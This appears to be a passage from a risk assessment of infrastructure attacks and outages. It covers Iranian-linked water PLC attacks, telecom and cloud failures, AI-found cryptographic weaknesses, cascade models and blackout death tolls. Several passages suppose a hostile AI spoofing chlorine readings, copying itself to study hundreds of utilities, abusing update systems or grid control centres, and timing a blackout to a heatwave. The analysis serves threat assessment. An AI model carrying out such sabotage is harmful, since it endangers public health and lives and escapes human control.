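The Pennsylvania intruders made a controller display an anti-Israel message. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, linked their campaign to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The campaign compromised at least 75 devices, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). An attack on the same make of controller left about 160 homes in rural Ireland without water for two days. Assuming 2.5 people per home, that is 800 person-days without water, which is tiny but more than any of the five incidents in the table caused.

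In Norway the open valve released about 500 litres a second, or roughly 7 million litres in four hours. The riverbed below could carry 20,000 litres a second, so the extra flow used 2.5% of its capacity. The harm depended on which valve the attackers found, and the same weak password on the gates of a large dam above a town could have been deadly.

### The attacks of July 2026

On Monday 27 July 2026 a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Attackers had shut down its controls. The city asked residents to use less water and drew on its tower, which usually holds two days' supply, while staff restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. The outage would have had to last 32 times as long to empty a full tower. Braham had less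 reserve in staff, with only two people in public works, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

Counts of the attacks vary because they measure different things. The FBI and EPA's joint notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), refers to utilities in at least seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* bases its higher figure on unnamed sources. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Some headlines reported this as 100 utilities, but one utility can own several systems, and a targeted system may have kept working.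 Minnesota alone counted more than 30 affected water systems. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that the state used "impacted" to mean investigators had confirmed malicious activity, and that some of these communities had no interruption in service.

The attackers mostly locked operators out of their controllers. According to the FBI and EPA, utilities could not monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it, and some reported flooding or a loss of pressure. CISA (2026) says the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation at utilities of all sizes. ASIS International reports that Plymouth, a Minnesota city of about 80,000, ran two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations by hand, and that its water levels and quality did not change.

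Locking people out is a fairly crude attack, because they notice. The FBI's advisory, last updated days before the Minnesota attacks, describes a worse one, in which intruders altered controllers so that shutdown and alarm functions no longer worked and equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone. The advisory covers several sectors and doesn't specify whether this victim was a water company. During the July wave, at least one organisation found unexplained changes in its controllers' programs at several sites, but the FBI and EPA did not connect those changes to any injury or contaminated water.

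None of these official statements presents evidence that the July attackers used AI. The attackers targeted equipment that anyone could reach over the internet, some of it still using the manufacturer's original password, so they didn't need much help. They may have used AI anyway. A separate advisory in August warned of AI-written attack scripts, though WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) describes that campaign as reconnaissance and preparation. By mid-August the US government had not officially blamed anyone for the July attacks, although many officials and security companies suspected Iran.

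### Contamination that nobody notices

Contamination of the water supply in May 2000 killed seven people and made more than 2,300 ill in Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,800. Computers played no part in the disaster. Heavy rain washed cattle manure carrying a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into a shallow well, and the utility was adding too little chlorine to kill it. Staff were supposed to measure the chlorine every day, but they often skipped the test and made up the figures. A laboratory told the manager on 17 May that samples were contaminated. The manager hid this from the health authorities and assured them that the water was safe. They worked out from the pattern of illness that the water was contaminated, and told people to boil it on 21 May, about nine days after the rain. Residents had to keep boiling their drinking water until December.

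False information caused this failure, and a hostile AI could imitate part of it by stopping the chlorine while showing operators normal readings. It would also need dirty water at the source. Unchlorinated water from a deep, clean well might harm few people, but water from a river downstream of farms or a city is much riskier. The AI would then have to fool the laboratory, or rely on somebody there behaving as the Walkerton manager did.

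Walkerton is also an argument for using computers. The public inquiry concluded that an automatic chlorine monitor with an alarm would have prevented the outbreak. The well had no such monitor, and the people who measured chlorine by hand did it badly. This casts doubt on Geer's preference for manual methods, at least for boring daily measurements.

About one in 700 Walkerton residents died. At that rate, ten million deaths would require contaminating the drinking water of nearly seven billion people. That number would be lower if the contaminant were deadlier or if hospital beds ran short, since doctors flew some of Walkerton's sickest patients to a larger city. But waterworks don't store deadlier germs that an intruder could release. An attacker who brought some would be carrying out a biological attack, and controlling the pumps would be of limited help.

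### Losing pressure

Stopping the water is easier than poisoning it and affects everyone on the network. Pressure normally pushes water out through any crack in a pipe. When the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can seep in, so officials tell people to boil their water after a pump failure. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune, all 13 boil-water advisories Minnesota had issued in 2025 by the time of the July tower malfunction followed a loss of pressure. Most such scares end without serious harm. In the three suburbs, schools and businesses closed, but tests found no contamination.

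A longer loss of water is more serious. Fire hydrants and sprinklers stop working, so a fire that a crew could normally put out may spread to the next building. Hospitals need water for sterilising instruments, cooling and kidney dialysis, which uses well over 100 litres per session. Toilets don't flush. Sewage can also flood streets or homes if a lift station stops, even while the taps still work.

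In August 2022, flooding worsened problems at a neglected treatment plant in Jackson, Mississippi, and about 150,000 people had little or no water pressure for around a week. Some schools closed, a medical centre lost its cooling, and fire crews brought their own water. The outage affected about thirty times as many people as Walkerton's contamination, but a far smaller proportion of them died, largely because everyone knew about it and the National Guard could hand out bottled water.

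Hidden contamination is therefore more dangerous to each person it reaches, but an attacker could more easily cause a loss of pressure in many places. A loss of pressure becomes deadly mainly if it lasts longer than the outside help, which could happen if an attacker wrecked large pumps or burst mains, or if the electricity also failed. Restoring the pressure too quickly can also burst more pipes.

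### Thousands of separate utilities

The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Most share no pipes with one another, so a failure in one usually can't spread through the water mains to another. But many utilities are too small to employ a security specialist. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, counts about 45,000 systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, and cites an estimate that about 80% of American water systems lack basic protections.

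The total of 152,000 water systems overstates the protection that fragmentation gives, because an attacker wouldn't need to hit them all. According to the same article, about 450 large systems and 4,500 medium-sized ones serve most of the population. But even the 450 large systems have different layouts, tanks and pumps. If a skilled team needed a month to learn how to do lasting damage at one of them, it would need more than 37 years to cover all 450. A capable AI running as 450 copies might do it in a month. Fragmentation protects the public partly by using up attackers' time, and that part of the protection would shrink if AI made expert labour cheap. An attacker would still have to learn each layout and find a way into each system.

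Shared suppliers make this easier, because small utilities that may already be badly defended can also have the same weaknesses. The FBI and EPA found that outside companies had set up similar networks for several victims, so an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into others the same way. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that in August 2026 attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control equipment to water utilities. Detailed plans of that kind could give an outsider some of the knowledge that the Maroochy attacker had gained through his work.

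But fragmentation also divides up the repair work. In July 2026, each Minnesota town had its own staff, who could go to the pumps without waiting for a national team. Two people were enough for Braham's plant. A large city might need crews at dozens of pumping stations on the same night, and it would have them only if it had kept enough staff who could run the stations by hand.

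## What stops when communications and shared software fail?

A crew can start a pump by hand, but first they have to know that it has stopped. The alert usually travels over a commercial phone network, which may also carry the town's card payments and emergency calls. Faults in such networks have cut off millions of people within minutes. Police in Australia linked two deaths to emergency calls that failed in September 2025.

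### The layers beneath a phone call

When someone makes a mobile call, the phone sends a radio signal to a nearby mast, and a cable carries the call from there to the phone company's mobile core. The core is a set of computers that identifies the caller and routes the call. A broken mast affects a few streets, but a company may have only a few core sites serving thousands of masts, so a core failure can affect a whole country.

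A card payment depends on more layers. The shop's terminal uses the domain name system (DNS) to turn the name of the bank's computer into a network address. Routers, which pass data between networks, choose a path using lists of routes that they constantly exchange. The bank's program may run in a cloud region, a cluster of data centres whose owner rents computers to thousands of other companies. Security software on those computers looks for intruders. Cryptography uses mathematics to hide the payment message and prove who sent it, which stops others from reading or forging it. Satellites provide connections where cables are impractical, such as at sea or on remote wind farms.

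The physical parts of communications networks fail often, but mostly one at a time. Anchors, fishing gear and other hazards damage undersea cables 150 to 200 times in a typical year, and few people notice because routers send the data along other cables. A faulty software update or setting can reach every machine of the same kind at once and cause a common-mode failure, in which many machines fail together from a single cause.

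### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, ran its mobile and fixed-line services through the same core network. Before dawn on 8 July 2022, staff cleaning up the settings of some routers deleted a filter that limited how many routes those routers passed on. The core routers then received too much routing data and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers took about 26 hours to restore it, according to the consultancy Xona Partners' review of the outage, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

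Rogers could have prevented the crash by limiting how much routing data the core routers would accept. The company had originally rated the work, one stage of a seven-stage upgrade, as high-risk. When the earlier stages went well, its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to "low", so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. Geer warned that people treat each year without a failure as proof of safety, and the algorithm made the same mistake within weeks.

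The repair was slow because Rogers relied on the failed network to fix it. Engineers normally reach distant routers through a management network, but at Rogers this ran through the core that had crashed. Staff also relied on Rogers phones, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. Engineers travelled to the routers. Xona Partners found that the engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause, partly because they had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to undo. They then had to reconnect mobile phones gradually, because millions of phones registering at once could have overloaded the network again.

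Many Rogers customers couldn't reach 9-1-1, the emergency number, even where a competitor's network was working. According to the full assessment published by the CRTC, Canada's telecoms regulator, many phones did not automatically switch to another network for emergency calls because Rogers' masts were still transmitting. Some calls got through on older equipment, and some newer phones did switch. More people might have reached 9-1-1 if the masts had stopped transmitting. Rogers also received public emergency alerts that it could not pass on to its mobile customers, and Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that carry 9-1-1 calls.

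After the outage, Rogers decided to build a separate core network for its mobile service, which Rogers (2022) estimated would cost C$261 million. Many phone companies use one core network for both mobile and fixed-line services because it is cheaper.

### Optus, 2023 and 2025

Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, had a similar failure on 8 November 2023. A routine software upgrade on another network caused a surge of routing data. Optus's routers, unlike Rogers's, had a limit on how much of this data they would accept, and about 90 of them disconnected themselves when the surge exceeded it. This protected the routers, much as relays protect equipment by tripping power lines, but around ten million people lost service for much of the day. Australia's regulator found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number, Triple Zero, and that Optus failed to check afterwards on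 369 people who had tried. The company paid more than A$12 million in penalties, according to The New Daily's *Optus cops $12m triple-zero fine over outage* (2024).

The next failure was much smaller but had worse consequences. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus and its contractor Nokia began a routine firewall upgrade in South Australia. An independent review by Kerry Schott, which Optus commissioned, found that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls (RNZ, 2025). Ordinary calls mostly still worked (The Nightly, *Optus triple-0 failure*), so there was little sign that anything was wrong. About 75% (roughly 450) of the 605 emergency calls attempted in the affected area failed, and police linked two deaths to the failed calls (The Nightly, 2026).

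Optus didn't know about the problem for 13 hours, although customers had told its call centre several times that emergency calls were failing. Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, a senior official's account to parliament, says Optus mentioned up to ten calls when it informed the government that afternoon. The statement linked three deaths to the outage, and Information Age reports that the first count was four. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging that it had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions.

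As in Canada, many phones failed to switch to a competitor's working network. Schott called this "most troubling" and thought it might affect the whole industry, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society. A backup that works only when a network fails completely is of little use in a partial failure, and an attacker who understood this could deliberately leave the masts running to keep phones from switching.

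A link between a death and a failed call doesn't prove that an ambulance would have saved the person. The number of deaths also depends heavily on who needs help during the outage. In mid-2026, more than 600 emergency calls failed during an outage at Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, and nobody has linked any deaths to it, according to Canstar. Even at the Optus rate of one death per 227 failed calls, ten million deaths would require about 2.3 billion failed calls. That is more than nine years' worth of emergency calls in the United States, where people make roughly 240 million a year. A phone outage would be far more dangerous during a war or an earthquake, when many more people need help at once.

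### Viasat, February 2022

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. The modems connected homes, businesses and some of Ukraine's armed forces to the internet through a satellite belonging to Viasat, an American company. The attackers broke into the network that managed them and used it to overwrite part of the modems' memory. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

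The satellite was undamaged, but many modems could no longer connect to it, so Viasat couldn't repair them remotely. It shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors. The military effect is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the armed forces had mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup.

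The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe made by the German manufacturer Enercon. The turbines kept generating because their own controllers ran them, just as a PLC can keep filling a water tower after it loses contact with the control room. Enercon needed weeks to reconnect them, and meanwhile a technician had to visit any turbine with a fault the company would usually fix remotely.

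Together, those turbines could produce about 11,000 MW. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough fast reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so stopping all the turbines on a windy day could have caused a serious emergency. The attackers had no known way to stop them. They controlled the modems, and the turbines did not need outside instructions to keep turning.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

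CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that watches for intruders from inside the kernel, the central part of the Windows operating system. If a program crashes there, the whole computer crashes. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small file describing new signs of an attack. The file required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

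CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft, but the disruption was wide because CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations, including airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling system fell behind.

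Withdrawing the file didn't repair the crashed computers. Many of them crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. Computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had crashed too. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of technicians worked at once, so about 97% of the computers were running again within a week.

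Companies let security software update itself quickly because new attacks appear every day. CrowdStrike sent these updates to all its customers at once, with less testing than it gave new versions of the program. The same speed would help a hostile AI that gained control of an update system, because it wouldn't need to break into each company separately. In 2017, Russian military hackers used updates to a Ukrainian tax program to spread NotPetya, malicious software that scrambled data beyond recovery. It reached companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk, and the US government put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya hit far fewer machines than CrowdStrike's mistake, but restoring them was harder because their data was gone.

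### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud company, and its oldest region is in northern Virginia. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the address of that region's main database service disappeared from DNS, the system programs use to look up internet addresses. The database was still running, but other programs couldn't find it.

AWS used several copies of a program to keep the address list up to date, so that the list would survive if one copy failed. Having more than one copy caused the outage, even though each did what its designers intended. One copy was running unusually slowly that night, and it overwrote a new list with an old one just as another copy was deleting old lists. This left no addresses at all. The programs could not correct the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

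Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the region needed about another eleven and a half to recover. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and they all had to check in again. To see why this can take so long, suppose 50,000 servers try to check in at once, the system can handle 1,000 a minute, and requests expire after ten minutes. It handles the first 10,000 in time, but the other 40,000 expire and rejoin the queue, and the system may then spend all its time on expired requests. AWS's engineers had to reduce the incoming work and restart parts of the system. Rogers had slowed the return of its customers' phones for much the same reason, and grid operators reconnect neighbourhoods gradually after a blackout.

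The outage in AWS's Virginia region disrupted messaging apps, games, payment services, British banks and the British tax authority. Some of the affected organisations were far from Virginia and may not have known that they depended on the region, since AWS ran parts of its worldwide service from there. Some internet-connected beds also stopped responding, and their manufacturer later gave owners a way to control them without the cloud. Companies could switch to another region only if they had copied their data there in advance, and this arrangement costs more.

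### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a run of outages in mid-November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), as well as the failure that grounded American flights. United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had problems. Many people suspected an attack, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

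Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for several prominent outages in the same week. Suppose 200 organisations are well known enough for an outage to make the national news, and each has an average of one such outage a year, at random times. That gives about four a week on average, and seven or more in roughly one week out of ten. However, the sewage attack at Maroochy looked like faulty equipment for weeks, so an early finding of no evidence of an attack is weaker than the result of a full investigation.

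The companies attributed the failures to ordinary faults. Microsoft's email and office services were disrupted for almost 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Microsoft traced the disruption to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments, and Apple blamed an internal update. The NSA lost an internal network for classified information during maintenance.

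AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff installed the fixes, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. As AI finds flaws faster, organisations have less time to test each fix, so they must either leave known flaws open for longer or risk breaking their own systems.

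The flight disruption on 13 November resembled the Rogers outage. Contractors were replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when a flood of data spread through the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overloaded the agency's ageing equipment. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the flood destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. The FAA allowed no departures for more than four hours and counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the stoppage didn't directly cause all of them.

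The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer of the routers at the source said its device had worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA allowed such work at remote sites during the day because it considered the risk low, according to *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026). Rogers had also rated the risk of its change as low.

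The failure caused enormous inconvenience, but air traffic can stop safely because aircraft on the ground can wait. Emergency calls and missile defence have no safe way to stop, because a heart attack or an incoming missile can kill people before the computers are working again.

### Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

Rival companies that share no computers or suppliers may still use the same mathematics. A software company uses a secret number to add a digital signature to each update it sends out. Each customer's computer checks the signature with a matching public number. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the secret number from the public one.

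In RSA, a widely used method, the public number includes the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 gives 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. For the numbers RSA normally uses, which have more than 600 digits, no published method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in any useful time. Anyone who could find the factors could forge the company's signature and send out a harmful update that customers' computers would accept as genuine, without breaking into the company. Buying a second product from a competitor would not help if it used the same method.

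On 5 December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics chosen to resist future quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they are withholding their methods.

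*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three days earlier, American security agencies had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. British officials also confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat. Neither the companies nor the agencies named the affected methods. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was at risk (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

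Some experts thought the alarm had gone too far and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Two days later, the joint statement confirmed that AI had found real weaknesses, but the companies did not say that anyone could already use them to read messages or forge signatures.

The warnings are consistent with one another because replacing cryptography takes years. If attackers need three years to turn a weakness into a working attack, an organisation that needs five years to replace its equipment is already two years late. A presidential order in June 2026 gave American agencies until 2035 to finish replacing their cryptography, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

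The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later. This is a serious risk for diplomatic secrets but a smaller one for infrastructure, where forged commands and updates are the greater danger. Reading yesterday's command to switch on a water pump is of little use to an attacker, although stolen plans and passwords might be useful.

Many older industrial controllers use no cryptography, so the new findings do not make the devices any weaker. Owners often protect these controllers by encrypting the connection between the control room and the site, and can usually replace the equipment at each end fairly easily. Newer controllers that check signatures with built-in methods may be harder to fix. Since control equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, a controller that a water company installs in 2026 could still be checking signatures the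 old way in 2040.

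## How far can a failure spread, and how many people could it kill?

Phone masts need electricity, and power companies need phones to direct their repair crews. When two services depend on each other, a failure in one can disrupt the other, which then makes the first failure worse. An attacker who set off such a loop would need to do less of the damage directly. The best-documented recent example began with cold weather.

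### Gas and electricity in Texas

Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and many of the wells and processing plants that supply the gas run on electricity. In February 2021 temperatures fell to about −14°C in Austin, and equipment froze at wells and power stations. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ran short of power and told local companies to disconnect customers. Some of those customers were gas facilities, which then delivered less gas, so power stations produced less electricity and the shortage grew.

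The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that ERCOT had not expected the power cuts to reduce the gas supply to power stations. Local companies had protected hospitals and police stations from the cuts, but not most of the gas facilities surveyed. Power cuts to gas facilities explain only part of the shortage. Across Texas and its neighbours, frozen equipment caused 44% of power station failures, and gas supply problems caused 27%. Many of the gas supply problems came from ice at the wells, not from power cuts.

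In the early hours of 15 February, the whole Texas grid nearly collapsed. Its frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to raise it before protective relays would disconnect another 17,000 MW of generation. The operators raised it in time by cutting off customers. Over the next two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the highest winter demand Texas had ever recorded. Power cuts to customers lasted almost three days and peaked at 20,000 MW.

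Local companies had planned to switch neighbourhoods off in turn, so that nobody would be without power for long. But some circuits supplied hospitals, and the rules reserved others for automatic emergency cuts, which left too few to rotate. Some people had no power for four days. More than 4.5 million people lost electricity, according to FERC and NERC. Officials told over 14 million to boil their water, because pipes had burst and power cuts had lowered the pressure. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

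Neighbouring grids also ran short, but they imported nearly 13,000 MW from milder regions further east and cut off far fewer customers. ERCOT's links to other grids could carry little more than 1,000 MW. Connections can therefore bring help as well as spread failures, and researchers who model networks disagree about which effect is stronger.

### What network models predict

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models failures that pass back and forth between two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station for electricity. Within each network, the nodes are linked at random, with k links per node on average. A node works only if its partner works and a chain of links connects it to the main cluster, the largest connected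 group in its own network.

Suppose a storm destroys some of the power stations. A few of the survivors lose their connection to the main cluster and stop. Their computers stop too, which cuts off other computers, whose power stations then stop in turn. This goes on until no more nodes fail. The share of nodes still working at the end, P, is the largest solution of one of these equations:

single network: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

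two dependent networks: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage. The term e^(−kP) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the working cluster, so the bracket is the chance that at least one does. With two networks, the node and its partner both need such a link, so the bracket is squared.

When P is small, the bracket is roughly equal to kP. The first equation then becomes P = pkP, so a single network keeps a working cluster as long as p is greater than 1/k, and that cluster shrinks gradually as p falls towards 1/k. The right-hand side of the second equation becomes pk²P², which is less than P when P is small enough, so a small cluster goes on losing nodes until none are left. The two networks therefore either keep a large cluster or collapse completely, and they collapse when p falls below about 2.46/k.

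With four links per node, a single network survives until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but two dependent networks survive only until they have lost about 39%. The equations give these results:

| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The sudden drop is worrying because operators who saw more than a third of the system still working might not realise that slightly more damage would destroy it. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes with very many links, are much less useful when two networks depend on each other. Hubs help a single network survive random failures, but in a dependent pair a hub can fail because it relies on a poorly connected node in the other network.

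Real grids don't work like this model. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, point out that when a line fails, electricity reroutes according to physical laws, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. Their test grid, based on Poland's, has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or about 2.4 links per node, since each link joins two nodes. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, two random networks this sparse that depended fully on each other would collapse without any damage.

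Korkali and colleagues connected their grid to a simulated communications network and made 5% of the nodes fail at random. A control centre used the communications network to detect overloaded lines and adjust supply or demand before more lines failed. The more nodes they connected, the smaller the blackout, whether the communications equipment had reliable batteries or a local power cut could disable it. Connections made the blackout worse only in a third design, in which the loss of a communications node immediately shut down the generators and cut off the customers at the same place. Korkali and colleagues consider that design unrealistic because engineers try to avoid it.

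The model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) falls between these results. In it, a few connections let a network pass excess load to its neighbours, but too many let the neighbours pass their own excess back. The extra connections made the largest cascades across the whole system bigger.

Korkali and colleagues' model is the most relevant to real grids because it includes the flow of power and the benefits of control systems. But it assumes that failures are random and that the control centre sends the right commands. A hostile AI that controlled the centre could use the connections that normally stop a cascade to help cause one. The Texas loop also suggests that details matter more than the number of connections. Gas and electricity depended on each other in roughly the way Buldyrev and colleagues describe, but a better list of customers protected from power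 cuts would have removed part of the loop at almost no cost.

### Counting the deaths

Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm, identifying them individually from death certificates, reporting forms and informal reports that they verified. They classed 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible, according to Marfa Public Radio's *Texas puts final estimate of winter storm death toll at 246*. The cold killed 161 people, and 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when they could not get dialysis or oxygen (Insurance Journal, 2022). Another 22 died on icy roads, 19 from carbon monoxide, ten in fires and nine from falls and similar injuries.

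This method misses deaths that nobody connects with the event, such as a heart attack in a cold flat. The alternative is to estimate how many people would normally have died and count the deaths above that number. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that BuzzFeed News did this for Texas and concluded that the true toll was probably four or five times the official count at the time, which was 151. That would be roughly 600 to 750 deaths.

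Anderson and Bell (2012) found that about 90 more people died than expected during the 2003 blackout in New York City. They estimated the normal number of deaths from records for 1987 to 2005, allowing for the weather and the season. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%. The likely reasons include stopped lifts and underground trains, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies, according to the review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*.

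The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is a good test of what an outage does by itself, because the weather was mild. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected from 2010 to 2024 records. It estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a likely range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the excess. Officials had confirmed only seven deaths in Spain. An earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths, but its range included zero.

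Konstantinoudis and Riou no longer found a clear excess of deaths in Spain when they looked at the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway. Adding more normal days also makes a small increase harder to detect, so the weekly figures can't show whether the deaths were only brought forward by a few days.

Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria destroyed most of its grid in September 2017. The government at first counted 64 deaths. Researchers at George Washington University compared deaths up to February 2018 with the pattern of earlier years, allowed for the many people who had left the island, and estimated 2,975 excess deaths. A team led from Harvard University instead surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 by the end of 2017. The range of that estimate was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the households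 reported only 38 deaths after the storm. The households blamed about a third of those deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. The George Washington figure is more reliable because it uses death records for the whole island.

The Harvard survey also found that the average household had gone 84 days without electricity by the end of the year. This makes it possible to compare the three blackouts roughly by person-days without power:

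| Blackout | People and average time without power | Excess deaths | Person-days per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million for about a day | 90 | about 90,000 |
| Spain, 2025 | 45 million for about eight hours | 167 | about 90,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million for 84 days | 2,975 | about 90,000 |

The close agreement is partly luck. Spain's range of 28 to 300 deaths gives 50,000 to more than 500,000 person-days per death. Puerto Rico's toll includes people who died because of floods and blocked roads, and some households still had no power in 2018. Still, one death per 100,000 person-days seems a reasonable rule of thumb when the weather is bearable and help arrives.

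### Was it the outage or the weather?

In Texas the same storm cut off power and brought the cold that made losing heat deadly, so the causes listed on death certificates can't fully separate the effects of the outage from those of the weather. Some of the 161 people who died of cold might have died even with the power on, and most of the road deaths probably had little to do with the outage.

*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) compared 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water with 943 that did not. Death rates were falling in both groups in early 2021 as residents received Covid vaccines, but they fell less in the homes that had an outage. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week in the second to fifth weeks after the storm, or roughly 40 extra deaths over those four weeks among the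 8,521 residents of the homes with outages.

The difference was larger, at 0.60 points, in homes that lost both power and water, although the range was wide (0.04 to 1.16). Homes that lost only one showed no statistically significant increase. This fits the idea that staff can find a substitute for one missing service but struggle when two fail together. Downer and colleagues left out the week of the storm and the week after, so they probably missed some of the earliest deaths.

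*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes with and without power after Hurricane Irma in 2017. It also found that losing power raised deaths, by about 25% in the first week and about 10% over the first month. Outages kill people who would have survived the storm alone, but both studies looked at some of the frailest people in society, and their results don't apply to everyone else.

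A blackout during extreme heat could be much deadlier. In 2023 a team led by Brian Stone of the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated a blackout of several days during a heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, where most people rely on air conditioning, and estimated that about 13,000 people would die, or 0.8% of the city's population. Nobody has observed such an event, and the estimate depends on how many people would stay in overheated homes. But a hostile AI could wait for a heatwave, so the average death toll from accidental blackouts in milder weather may understate how many people an attack could kill.

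### The Lloyd's blackout scenario

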